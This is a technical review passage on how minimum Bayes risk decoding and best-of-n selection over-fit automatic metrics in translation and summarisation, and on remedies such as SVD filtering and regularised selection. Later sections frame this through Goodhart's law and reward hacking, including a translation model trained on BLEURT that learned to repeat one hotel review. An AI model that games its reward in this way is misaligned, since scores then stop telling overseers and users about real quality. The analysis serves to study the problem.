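Soetedjo and colleagues standardised each metric's scores across the systems they compared, then averaged the scores from the metrics not used for selection. With 256 pseudo-references, this average was above the baseline for all five utility metrics. Over-fitting here mostly means that the utility metric rose disproportionately, not that the other metrics fell. For German-English, the average fell only when BLEU was the utility metric. On XSum, a collection of news articles with short summaries, it rose with all four utility metrics they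 tried.

Four pseudo-references were too few. With that number, the off-target average for English-German fell below the baseline for every utility metric except COMET. COMET's average is somewhat inflated because it includes CometKiwi, a closely related metric.

Soetedjo and colleagues warn that a larger candidate pool gives the selection more chances to exploit a metric's quirks. They did not test this, because they kept the number of candidates at 256 and varied only the number of pseudo-references. Adding pseudo-references makes each candidate's average score more reliable, but it does not add candidates that could win with an inflated score.

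The disproportion also appeared with two variants of MBR decoding. One weights the pseudo-references by their probability under the translation model, and the other computes only some of the pairwise scores and estimates the rest. When the first variant used BLEURT as the utility metric, BLEURT rose by 7.49 points and BLEU fell by 1.82. Neither variant changes the metric, so neither was likely to remove its biases.

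### Filtering the matrix

The remedy is called SVD-MBR, after singular value decomposition. This method breaks a matrix into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size. Each pattern is the product of one column of numbers and one row of numbers, and a matrix that consists of a single such pattern has rank one. SVD-MBR works as follows:

1. Score every candidate against every pseudo-reference. Each candidate has a row in the matrix and each pseudo-reference a column.
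2. Subtract the mean of the whole matrix from every score, and divide by the standard deviation of the whole matrix.
3. Decompose the result and keep only the *k* largest patterns, where *k* is 1, 2 or 3.
4. Add these patterns together to get a smoothed matrix.
5. Average each row of the smoothed matrix and select the candidate with the highest average.

The idea is that agreement among the samples forms a few large patterns, while noise spreads over many small ones. For English-German, the largest pattern accounted for 76.5% of the variance with COMET and 48.4% with BLEU. Other researchers had already used this structure to save computation, but not to reduce over-fitting.

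An invented example with three candidates and ten pseudo-references shows what the filter can do. Nine of the pseudo-references produce the same set of standardised scores for the candidates, and the tenth produces a different set.

| Candidate | Each of nine pseudo-references | Tenth pseudo-reference | Plain average | Average after filtering, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.80 | **0.90** |
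| B | 0.8 | 1.0 | **0.82** | 0.71 |
| C | −1.8 | 0.0 | −1.62 | −1.61 |

Ordinary MBR decoding selects B because of one odd pseudo-reference, perhaps a hallucination that happens to resemble B. The filter gives that pseudo-reference's column almost no weight because its scores do not follow the main pattern, so it selects A.

### Results by metric and task

The next table shows how much filtering changed the average off-target score, compared with ordinary MBR decoding using the same metric and 256 pseudo-references. Bold marks statistically significant gains. The units depend on which systems are compared, so the sizes of the changes are not strictly comparable between the two directions.

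| Utility metric | English-German, *k* = 1 | English-German, *k* = 2 | German-English, *k* = 1 | German-English, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.085 | −0.119 | +0.050 | +0.008 |
| chrF | −0.116 | **+0.060** | −0.148 | −0.022 |
| BLEURT | **+0.210** | **+0.124** | +0.051 | +0.045 |
| COMET | +0.010 | +0.032 | −0.022 | **+0.081** |
| BERTScore | **+0.086** | **+0.039** | **+0.343** | **+0.156** |

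BERTScore benefited most consistently from the filter. For German-English with *k* = 1, all five other metrics rose by 0.25 to 0.51 points, while BERTScore fell by 0.02. The filter did not reliably help the overlap metrics, probably because BLEU's largest pattern accounts for less than half of the variance, so a strict filter discards useful information along with the noise.

Results for summarisation were similarly mixed. Filtering helped BERTScore significantly at *k* = 2, but helped ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, only at *k* = 3. With ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, or with an average of several ROUGE metrics, it lowered the off-target average at every *k*. No single *k* was best in all cases, and Soetedjo and colleagues compared values of *k* on the test sets, so the best figures are probably a little optimistic.

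Filtering produced its largest English-German gain with BLEURT at *k* = 1, but even there most of the over-fitting remained. It removed 1.01 of the 7.36 points that BLEURT had gained and restored 0.56 of the 1.38 BLEU points lost. The off-target average did not change for 1,475 of the 2,037 sentences, rose for 327 and fell for 235. The difference between the number of rises and falls is too large to attribute to chance.

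With COMET as the utility metric and *k* = 2, filtering raised the COMET score by a further 0.17 points. It seems to estimate COMET's preferred candidate more accurately without correcting that preference. Filtering also helped little with small pools, where scores on the off-target metrics had fallen most. With four pseudo-references and *k* = 1, it lowered the English-German average for all five utility metrics.

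Filtering could change individual sentences a lot. For a German sentence about the broadcasters ServusTV and ORF, ordinary MBR decoding with COMET selected "Neither TV nor ARF do that", while the filtered version selected "Neither Servus TV nor ORF do that". With BLEU, filtering replaced "Does that happen to them?" with "Is it going to them?", where the reference was "does that work for you?". Soetedjo and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate a success and a failure, so the examples do not show how often filtering repairs a name.

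No human rated the outputs. Soetedjo and colleagues argue that automatic metrics are enough to show reduced over-fitting, and leave an MQM evaluation to future work. But a better off-target average does not necessarily mean better translations. In the 2021 study by Freitag and colleagues, selecting with BLEURT also lowered BLEU, yet translators found fewer errors in the output. A filter that lowers BLEURT to raise BLEU could therefore undo part of a real improvement.

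### Why a constant preference survives

Soetedjo and colleagues describe the noise in the matrix as the metric's bias. That description fits errors in particular pairings, such as the tenth column in the example, but not a preference that depends only on the candidate.

In the earlier four-candidate example, the metric's bonus for C adds 0.1 to every entry in C's row and nothing elsewhere. This pattern is the product of a column (0, 0, 0.1, 0) and a row of ones, so it has rank one, and the filter is designed to keep such patterns. Quality that raises a candidate's score equally against every pseudo-reference has the same form. If candidate *i* has quality *q*ᵢ and bonus *b*ᵢ, its row contains *q*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ in every column. The matrix contains only the sum, so no calculation on the matrix alone can separate the two.

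The standardisation does not remove the bonus. Subtracting one number from the whole matrix and dividing by another only rescales the bonus to *b*ᵢ/σ, which is still the same in every column. Soetedjo and colleagues confirmed that standardising without filtering never changed which candidate won. Standardising each row separately would remove the bonus, but it would also give every row an average of zero, so all the candidates would tie. Standardising each column separately would leave a candidate's advantage in place.

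One can also check the filtering step directly. Let **V**ₖ hold the row patterns that the filter keeps, scaled to length one, and let *n* be the number of pseudo-references. The smoothed matrix equals **MV**ₖ**V**ₖᵀ, so the new score of candidate *i* is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,m_{ij}\qquad\text{with}\qquad \mathbf{w}=\frac{1}{n}\mathbf{V}_k\mathbf{V}_k^{\top}\mathbf{1}$$

SVD-MBR is therefore a vote in which some pseudo-references count more than others. In the example, the nine that agree each have a weight of about 0.1, and the tenth has a weight close to zero. The constant part of a candidate's row becomes (*q*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ) times the sum of the weights. Reweighting the pseudo-references scales quality and bonus by the same factor, so it cannot change one relative to the other.

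If the metric had added 0.3 to B's score in all ten comparisons in the example, B would have led in every column, and the filter would have selected it instead of A. The hotel review that Yan and colleagues found is a real and extreme case of this, because its row in a matrix of BLEURT scores would be high and nearly constant.

Some preferences that depend on both texts also partly survive. A penalty on the squared difference in length, (ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ)², expands to ℓᵢ² − 2ℓᵢℓⱼ + ℓⱼ², a sum of three rank-one patterns. How much of the penalty remains depends on *k* and on the size of the other patterns.

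This argument fits the results for BLEURT, where filtering preserved 86% of the gain on the utility metric. It also suggests another reading of COMET's 76.5%, which is that the largest pattern may dominate partly because COMET's score depends more on the candidate than on the pseudo-reference. Real quality and bias both depend more on the candidate too.

Separating a metric's bias from real quality requires information from outside the score matrix, such as human ratings or a metric with different faults. One could also score each candidate against references for other sentences, as Guo and Vosoughi did when they measured BERTScore's preference for short summaries. A high score against those references cannot come from having the right meaning, although it might come from good grammar rather than bias.

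### Errors that more pseudo-references can remove

Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, analyse the same matrix by comparing it with human judgement. Let *û*ᵢ be the quality that a human would assign to candidate *i*, *u*ᵢⱼ its score against pseudo-reference *j*, and *ū*ᵢ its average score. Averaged over the candidates, the squared error of MBR decoding's estimate is

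$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[(\hat u_i-\bar u_i)^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\big[(\hat u_i-u_{ij})^2\big]}_{\text{bias}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\big[(\bar u_i-u_{ij})^2\big]}_{\text{diversity}}$$

Here "bias" means the average squared error of a single comparison, which includes random errors as well as systematic preferences. Diversity measures how much a candidate's scores differ between pseudo-references. It is subtracted because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average.

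Suppose a human would rate a candidate 0.6, and three pseudo-references give it 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average is 0.7, so the squared error is 0.01. The first term is 0.037 and diversity is 0.027, so their difference is also 0.01. If the metric adds 0.1 to all three scores, diversity stays at 0.027 but the first term rises to 0.067, and the squared error quadruples to 0.04. A constant preference therefore increases the error without adding diversity to offset it.

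More pseudo-references do not remove such a preference, as the four-candidate example showed. Kamigaito and colleagues derive a version of the formula in which a variance term shrinks as pseudo-references are added but a covariance term does not. A simple case shows the consequence. If every comparison contains a constant bonus *b* and an independent random error with variance σ², the expected squared error is

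$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If the bonus is 0.1 and random errors have a typical size of 0.2, the expected squared error is 0.02 with four pseudo-references and 0.0102 with 256. Nearly all of the error at 256 comes from the bonus. This may be why off-target scores improved so much when Soetedjo and colleagues raised the number of pseudo-references from 4 to 256, even though the utility metric still gained disproportionately.

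The decomposition can diagnose problems but not correct them, and it requires a human rating of every candidate. Kamigaito and colleagues replace the rating with the metric's own score against a human-written reference. This substitute can reveal poor pseudo-references but not a constant preference in the metric, because the preference adds the same bonus to both scores and the bonus cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

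They tested the theory on six datasets for translation, summarisation and image captioning, using five ways of producing pseudo-references. Unmodified sampling had the largest approximate error on all but one dataset, yet it sometimes gave the best results, which they attribute to its greater diversity. However, diversity is not valuable in itself, since adding random noise to the scores increases it but increases the first term by more.

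Kamigaito and colleagues also proposed a remedy: averaging the scores of several versions of a metric trained from different random starting points. With 64 pseudo-references, going from one version of COMET to eight raised the English-German score from 85.9 to 86.1 and the English-Russian score from 87.5 to 87.6. In summarisation and captioning, where they used BERTScore, the gains were 0.1 to 0.4 points. Using eight versions requires eight times as many metric runs. Averaging can reduce the effect of random differences between training runs, but all eight versions are trained on the same data, so they probably share the biases that come from it. Combining different kinds of metric, as Kovacs and colleagues did, has a better chance of removing those biases. Kamigaito and colleagues also evaluated the outputs with the same metric they had used for selection, so their gains do not show whether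 over-fitting fell.

### Scoring in both directions

A third approach uses the fact that many metrics give a different score when the hypothesis and the reference change places. In their noisy-channel version of MBR decoding, Sakai and colleagues select the candidate with the highest value of

$$\sum_{j}\sqrt{P(r_j\mid h_i)^{\alpha}\,P(h_i)^{\beta}\,P(h_i\mid r_j)^{\gamma}\,P(r_j)^{\delta}}$$

The four terms are metric scores scaled to sum to one, not probabilities from the translation model. *P*(*h*ᵢ | *r*ⱼ) is the candidate's share of all the scores against one pseudo-reference, and *P*(*r*ⱼ) represents how high the scores against that pseudo-reference are overall. The other two terms come from the reverse comparison, in which the pseudo-reference is the hypothesis and the candidate is the reference. Setting γ and δ to 1 and the other weights to 0 gives ordinary MBR decoding.

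Reversing the comparison, so that the candidate becomes the reference, could remove some preferences that filtering cannot. If COMET favours a candidate only when it is the hypothesis, that bonus disappears. Each pseudo-reference still has its own bonus, but it affects all the candidates alike. However, the metric now scores how well the other samples match the candidate instead of scoring the candidate as a translation, so what it learned from human ratings about good hypotheses has less influence on the choice.

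BERTScore's F1 stays the same when the hypothesis and reference are swapped, so swapping them adds no information and removes none of the metric's preferences. chrF is symmetric only when β, its weight on recall, is 1, though Sakai and colleagues list it as symmetric. Müller and Sennrich had already found that making a metric symmetric did not stop MBR decoding from selecting short translations.

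Sakai and colleagues tried nine values from 0 to 2 for each weight, or 6,561 combinations. Raising α, the weight on *P*(*r*ⱼ | *h*ᵢ), lowered the scores for BLEU and chrF, and for COMET once α was above 0.25. For BERTScore, moderately high values of α raised the scores, which Sakai and colleagues attribute to its symmetric matching of tokens. Since swapping the candidate and reference leaves BERTScore unchanged, the benefit must come from the rescaling, which divides a candidate's scores by their total. This removes any factor common to all of a candidate's scores, whether it comes from the metric's preference or a real advantage in quality.

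They evaluated every setting with the same metric they had used for selection. When the COMET score falls as the reversed comparison gains weight, the translations may be worse, or they may only have lost an unwarranted bonus in the score. In the one transfer test they report, the best weights from the 2022 English-German test set raised chrF on the 2023 set from 50.05 to 50.18. They had chosen those weights to maximise chrF, and report no off-target scores or human ratings for the result.

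## What the cases share: Goodhart's law

A system that combines metrics, filters the score matrix or scores in both directions still selects by a score that only approximates quality. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, where he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it to control something. The usual wording today is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

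In MBR decoding, the regularity that Goodhart's law refers to is the agreement between a metric and human ratings, which researchers measure on ordinary translations. The pressure on it comes from choosing the best-scoring of a hundred or a thousand samples. The popular wording of the law overstates what happened in some of the experiments. MBR decoding with BLEURT still produced better English-German translations than beam search, but BLEURT was no longer a good measure of how much better they were.

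### Four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- **Regressional.** The measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise.
- **Extremal.** Selection reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship between measure and goal, and the relationship no longer holds there.
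- **Causal.** Someone intervenes in the system and thereby changes the relationship, like a teacher who raises test scores by editing them.
- **Adversarial.** Another agent with different goals exploits the measure.

Regressional and extremal effects need only selection. MBR decoding with a fixed model only selects, so its failures should be of these two kinds.

The regressional effect is present in every case, because no metric is exact. Translators found a much smaller improvement in BLEURT's selections than the BLEURT scores indicated, and the effect accounts for at least part of that difference. Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme also classes length bias and COMET's weakness on numbers and names as regressional, although neither is random. The score contains extra error when a metric responds to something irrelevant to the goal, such as length, or barely responds to something the goal depends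 on, such as the right year. Selection then favours translations whose scores are inflated by that error. The Gemini translations that were fluent but wrong also fit this description, because fluency affects the scores more reliably than accuracy does.

Papers differ on which effects they count as causal. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) count a preference for long answers as causal when length and quality only share a cause, such as how informative the answer is. Selecting long answers then need not produce informative ones. Manheim and Garrabrant call an effect causal only if someone intervenes, and selection is not an intervention because it does not alter any answer. The difference matters little in practice, since Gao and colleagues expect the causal effect in their experiments to look like the regressional one.

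Some failures are better described as extremal. QE decoding sometimes returned translations unrelated to the source, and high-temperature sampling let BLEURT select improbable wording that translators marked as wrong. Metrics are trained mainly on outputs from working translation systems, which rarely look like these. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the two variants to interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply.

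The hotel review is also extremal, since BLEURT's training data can hardly have prepared it for one text offered as the translation of every source sentence. It is arguably causal as well, because training on a metric changes the process that generates the translations. A high BLEURT score usually meant that the model had translated the sentence well before this training, but afterwards it meant that the model had learned to produce text that BLEURT scores highly.

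None of these failures is adversarial in the strict sense, because no translation model in these experiments had goals of its own, but the WMT contests come closest. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a "cobra effect", in which a reward for a good measurement changes how people behave. The name comes from a supposed bounty in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Teams that expect an automatic ranking have a reason to train on metrics like those it uses. The human evaluation weakens that incentive because it decides the final result.

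### Quality, metric error and sampling noise

One can write the average score of candidate *i* as

$$\bar u_i=q_i+e_i+\varepsilon_i$$

Here *q*ᵢ is the quality a human would see. The metric error *e*ᵢ is the difference between score and quality that would remain if the system could compare the candidate with infinitely many samples from the model. It includes the metric's biases and the effect of mistakes that the samples share. The sampling noise εᵢ exists because the system has only *N* pseudo-references. If the noise in one comparison has variance τ², εᵢ has variance τ²/*N*. Of the three terms, only εᵢ shrinks as *N* grows.

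Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, prove a bound with a similar structure. It limits how much worse MBR decoding's choice can be than the best choice under the human distribution. One term falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. Another depends on how closely the model matches human writers. When the metric differs from the true utility, the bound gains a term that does not depend on the number of samples. The proof assumes that the metric is an inner product of two embeddings, which they note is untrue of COMET and MetricX. It therefore does not cover the metrics with the most severe over-fitting, though its conclusion about metric error agrees with the simple decomposition.

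### How much of a winning score is quality

Suppose that sampling noise is negligible and that quality and metric error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 independent normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores on average 3.55 points above the average candidate. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so each accounts for about 1.77 points of that lead.

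The table shows the winner's expected lead over the average candidate. As in the comparison with off-target metrics, quality's share of this lead is σ_q²/(σ_q² + σ_e²), where σ_q and σ_e are the standard deviations of quality and error. If σ_q is only 0.5 while σ_e is still 1, the share is 0.25/1.25, or a fifth.

| Candidates | Score lead, σ_q = 1 | Quality lead, σ_q = 1 | Score lead, σ_q = 0.5 | Quality lead, σ_q = 0.5 |
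|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.72 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.80 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.62 | 0.72 |

With 100 candidates, halving the spread of quality cuts the real gain by more than two thirds but the apparent gain by only a fifth, so a developer watching the utility metric would hardly notice the loss. This fits the earlier explanation that selection with a single metric helped Gemini so little because a better model's samples differ less in quality. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern in chatbots. The larger of their two language models gained less real reward from selection, but the gap between apparent and real reward was almost the same for both.

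Sampling noise matters only when there are few pseudo-references. Suppose quality and metric error again each have a standard deviation of 1, and each comparison adds noise with a standard deviation of 2, independent between candidates. With four pseudo-references, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates is 1.45 points better in quality than average. With 100 pseudo-references it is 1.76 points better, and with infinitely many it would be 1.77. Adding more than 100 barely helps because it reduces only the sampling noise, not the metric error, which accounts for half the variance in the noise-free score.

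### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the regressional effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers managers who estimate the value of several options and take the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the estimate of the chosen option is too high on average, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to be chosen. If three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85, and the manager can expect to be disappointed by that amount.

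The disappointment shrinks as the true values get further apart, as the corrected figures in Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm. In the translation example with 100 candidates, it is 2.24 points when quality varies by 0.5 and 1.77 points when quality varies by 1.

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In the example, halving every lead corrects the winner's from 3.55 to 1.77. The same candidate still wins, because multiplying every lead by the same number does not change their order.

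Discounting scores for metric error changes the choice only when the metric is less reliable for some candidates than for others. Suppose a conventional translation scores 3.0 above average and one with unusual wording scores 3.5 above. If the error variance equals the quality variance for the conventional translation but is three times as large for the unusual one, the discounted scores are 1.5 and 0.88 above average, so the decoder picks the conventional translation. A developer would need human ratings of both kinds of translation to estimate those variances.

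### When selection makes things worse

Independent error wastes part of the selection but never reverses it. To see why, let *w*(*s*) be *n* times the probability that a candidate with score *s* wins against *n* − 1 others. A higher score never makes winning less likely, so *w* never decreases, and its average over all candidates is 1. The expected quality of the winner is the average of *q* · *w*(*q* + *e*). Now hold the error *e* fixed. As *q* rises, *w*(*q* + *e*) rises or stays the same, so their covariance cannot be negative, and

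$$\mathbb{E}\big[q\,w(q+e)\mid e\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[q]\;\mathbb{E}\big[w(q+e)\mid e\big]$$

Averaging over *e* gives an expected quality of at least 𝔼[*q*], the quality of an average sample. The argument requires only that error and quality be independent, not that they be normally distributed.

The comparison here is with an average sample, which beam search and greedy decoding usually beat. Selection can therefore lose to them even when the metric has no systematic bias. This may explain some of the losses in the Gemini experiment and when BLEURT selected from a weak translation model. Checking this would require raters to score random samples from the same pools.

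Selection does worse than a random sample only if the metric's error is negatively correlated with quality. With normal distributions, the winner's expected quality rises or falls with the sign of σ_q² + cov(*q*, *e*), so selection is harmful only when the correlation between quality and error is below −σ_q/σ_e. This is impossible when quality and error vary equally, because the correlation would have to be below −1. If error has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation must be below −0.5 when quality has a standard deviation of 0.5, and below −0.2 when it has one of 0.2. The less the candidates differ in quality, the weaker the negative correlation needed to make selection harmful. A metric that slightly favours smooth but inaccurate wording might therefore be useful with an old translation model and harmful with a new one whose candidates are closer in quality.

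The effect of selection also depends on how heavy the error's tail is. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies independent errors with heavy tails, where extreme values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. If the error has a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, the highest scores come almost entirely from error, and the average quality of those outputs falls back to that of an unselected output. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, quality keeps rising with the score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that with power-law errors, measure and goal can correlate negatively among the top scores. A larger pool could then undo the gain from a smaller one, although by the argument above it could not push quality below that of the average sample.

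Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. The scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chatbot were approximately normal, which suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed. They add that independence probably fails in practice. The translation studies did not measure the tails of their metrics' errors. BLEURT's score for the hotel review shows that enormous errors exist, but not how often a translation model would sample a translation with such an error.

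### How far selection can move the output

The limit that keeps selection from returning very rare texts, such as the hotel review, has a short proof. Suppose a model produces a certain text with probability *p*, and a system draws *n* independent samples and returns one of them. It can return the text only if at least one sample is that text, which happens with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n\ \le\ np$$

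Selection therefore makes any output at most *n* times as likely, whatever the rule or metric. The proof covers MBR decoding, QE decoding and combinations of metrics. When the pseudo-references are separate from the candidates, *n* counts only the candidates.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, averages the logarithm of this ratio over the outputs the system returns. No ratio exceeds *n*, so the divergence is at most log *n*, which is 4.85 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for 128 samples and 6.91 for 1,000.

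Researchers often use a smaller figure for the divergence, log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, in best-of-*n* selection, which gives each sample a fixed score and keeps the highest-scoring one. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this figure is an upper limit, not the exact value that earlier papers had assumed. For 128 samples the limit is 3.86 nats, but if a model has only two equally likely outputs, the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large *n* is.

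The smaller limit also holds for MBR decoding, even though a candidate's score there depends on the rest of the pool. If a set of outputs has total probability *a*, the pool contains a member of it with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ, and no selection rule can return a member more often than that. Best-of-*n* reaches this maximum for its top-scoring outputs, so no other rule can concentrate its choices more.

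A low divergence does not guarantee quality. If the model makes a particular mistake once in a hundred samples, selection from 128 candidates could return that mistake for up to 72% of sentences. This helps explain why selection from a fixed model produced failures the model was already prone to, such as wrong years, omitted details and misread phrases, while the hotel review appeared only after repeated training.

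### Best-of-n selection with a reward model

Chatbot developers encountered the same problem with best-of-*n* selection, in which they sample *n* answers and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. QE decoding is this procedure with a translation metric as the reward model, while MBR decoding replaces the single score with an average over comparisons.

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements. Because human ratings are expensive, they let one large reward model play the part of the human and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, selected answers with those, and tracked the gold reward. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under best-of-*n* selection followed

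$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

It rises until *d* = α/(2β), then falls. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve on pools of up to 1,000 answers and correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results.

Since independent normal error cannot produce a fall in the gold reward, Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to extremal failures, in which selected answers leave the range where the reward model is accurate. They relate the regressional effect to α, which is smaller for the gold reward than for the score used in selection. The study cannot detect faults that the gold model shares with the reward models trained to imitate it. It also gives little indication of where the peak would lie in translation. The distance *d* grows slowly with the pool, from at most 1.96 with 128 candidates to at most 2.43 with 1,000, so the peak may come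 at an ordinary pool size or only at an impractically large one.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, derive such a rise and fall for questions with right and wrong answers. Best-of-*n* succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. In small pools the average scores decide this contest, and in large pools the spread does. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy rises and then falls. For normal scores, the turning point is near

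$$n^{*}=e^{\frac12\left(\Delta_\mu/\Delta_\sigma\right)^2}$$

where Δ_μ is the lead of right answers in mean score, and Δ_σ is how much larger the standard deviation of scores is among wrong answers. Suppose right answers lead by 1 point on average and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the scores of wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, the turning point is near 3,000 samples. If it is 1.5, the turning point is near 7. The formula is a rough guide, especially at such small numbers.

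The same idea applies to translations, even though they are not simply right or wrong. Translations can be bad in many ways, some of them unlike the metric's training data, so the scores of bad translations may well vary more than those of good ones. This would explain why QE decoding from 1,000 unfiltered samples performed so badly and why excluding improbable tokens before selection helped, but no one has tested the explanation on those data.

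This work suggests several remedies. Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point from the scores alone and stop sampling early. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use a sample of true rewards to tune the strength of selection. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) limits how far selection may depart from the model, using a different measure of divergence. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also proposes a more pessimistic way of choosing with a single reward model, and cites earlier evidence that combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation without eliminating it. The same is likely true of combining translation metrics, since the metrics share some faults.

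### Agreement among samples as a brake

MBR decoding itself can serve as a remedy. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, select the answer *h* with the highest value of

$$R(x,h)+\beta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}U(h,r_j)$$

where *R* is the reward model's score and *U* is the similarity of two answers. With β at zero this is best-of-*n* selection, and with a very large β it is MBR decoding. The similarity term acts as a regulariser, a penalty on straying too far, because an answer unlike the other samples gets a low average.

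Jinnai and colleagues make this precise with the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. If the second distribution is a single answer, every sample must move to that answer. When the distance between two answers is their dissimilarity, the Wasserstein distance is the answer's average dissimilarity to the samples, and MBR decoding selects the answer that minimises it. KL divergence is less suitable because it treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as entirely different texts.

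Jinnai and colleagues tested the method on up to 128 answers per question, with three weak reward models whose rankings correlated at only 0.32 to 0.40 with those of a stronger one called Eurus. Adding the similarity term lowered the score on the weak reward model and, in most settings, raised the Eurus score above those of both best-of-*n* and MBR decoding. They also chose β using Eurus and collected no human ratings, so the result shows better agreement with a stronger model, but not necessarily better answers for people.

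It may seem odd that MBR decoding over-fits in translation and prevents over-fitting here. The difference lies in the utility metric. Jinnai and colleagues used the cosine similarity of two sentence embeddings, which contains no learned opinion about what a good answer looks like. A metric trained on ratings does contain one. As a simplification, split its score into a similarity and a judgement of the hypothesis alone, *u*(*h*, *r*) = *s*(*h*, *r*) + *g*(*h*). Averaged over the pseudo-references, the score becomes

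$$g(h)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s(h,r_j)$$

This is Jinnai and colleagues' formula, with *g* as the reward model. MBR decoding with COMET or BLEURT is therefore partly best-of-*n* selection, and the metric's training fixes the balance that β would otherwise control. COMET's actual score does not divide so neatly, but Ichihara and colleagues also observe that such metrics learn both to measure utility and to estimate quality. The split also fits the finding that MBR decoding inflated the chosen metric's own scores less with BERTScore, which does not estimate quality, than with BLEURT or COMET.

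The similarity term protects only against errors that most samples do not share. The arithmetic of the wrong year applies to any mistake. If a fraction *f* of the samples contain it, and the metric subtracts δ whenever two texts differ on that point, the mistake puts a candidate at an average disadvantage of

$$\delta\,(1-2f)$$

If a tenth of the samples contain the mistake, making it lowers a candidate's expected score by 0.8δ. At 40% it lowers the score by only 0.2δ, and at 60% it raises the score by 0.2δ. A metric that is very sensitive to the difference then makes matters worse, because the increase grows with δ. This can happen when a model habitually misreads an idiom, so that most samples contain the mistake.

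Drawing more samples does not correct a mistake that the samples share. Kamigaito and colleagues prove that if samples are independent once the best candidate is known, additional samples never reduce the information about that candidate, but add less and less of it. Samples that repeat the same mistake violate this condition. A QE metric or reward model that takes the source as input can in principle penalize the mistake, which is an argument for combining it with MBR decoding, as long as it does not make the same error on the idiom.

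### Whether this is reward hacking

Researchers use "reward hacking" in a broad and a narrow sense. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies it whenever optimisation produces responses with a high predicted reward but no correspondingly high true value. Nearly every case fits this definition, including the selection with BLEURT that reduced errors, because the score rose more than quality did. Khalaf and colleagues use the term only when there is a point beyond which stronger selection lowers the true reward while the measured reward keeps rising.

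Training on a metric meets the narrow definition most clearly. As BLEURT rose, the English-German model went from translating to repeating a hotel review. The evidence for selection is weaker. In the Gemini experiment, selecting with a single metric improved that metric's score while making some language pairs significantly worse than greedy decoding, but the experiment compared two methods, not two strengths of selection. At a higher temperature, BLEURT and the error rate both rose, but the temperature also changed the samples. The main translation studies collected human ratings at only one pool size, so they could not have found a point where stronger selection starts to lower quality.

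The phrase also suggests an intent to exploit the metric, which fits training better than MBR decoding, since each training update moves the model towards whatever scores well. In MBR decoding the model never receives a score. It samples translations as it would have done anyway, and a fixed rule picks one of them, so there is no reason to look for a motive in the model or to expect a better-behaved model to cure the problem.

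Blaming the reward can also mislead. If most samples contain the same mistranslation, MBR decoding will select it even with a metric that compares texts perfectly, and the translation model is at fault. If greedy decoding beats the selected translations only because the average sample is poor, the sampling method may be the cause. When a score has risen more than quality, "over-fitting the metric" is the safer description because it does not imply that quality has fallen.
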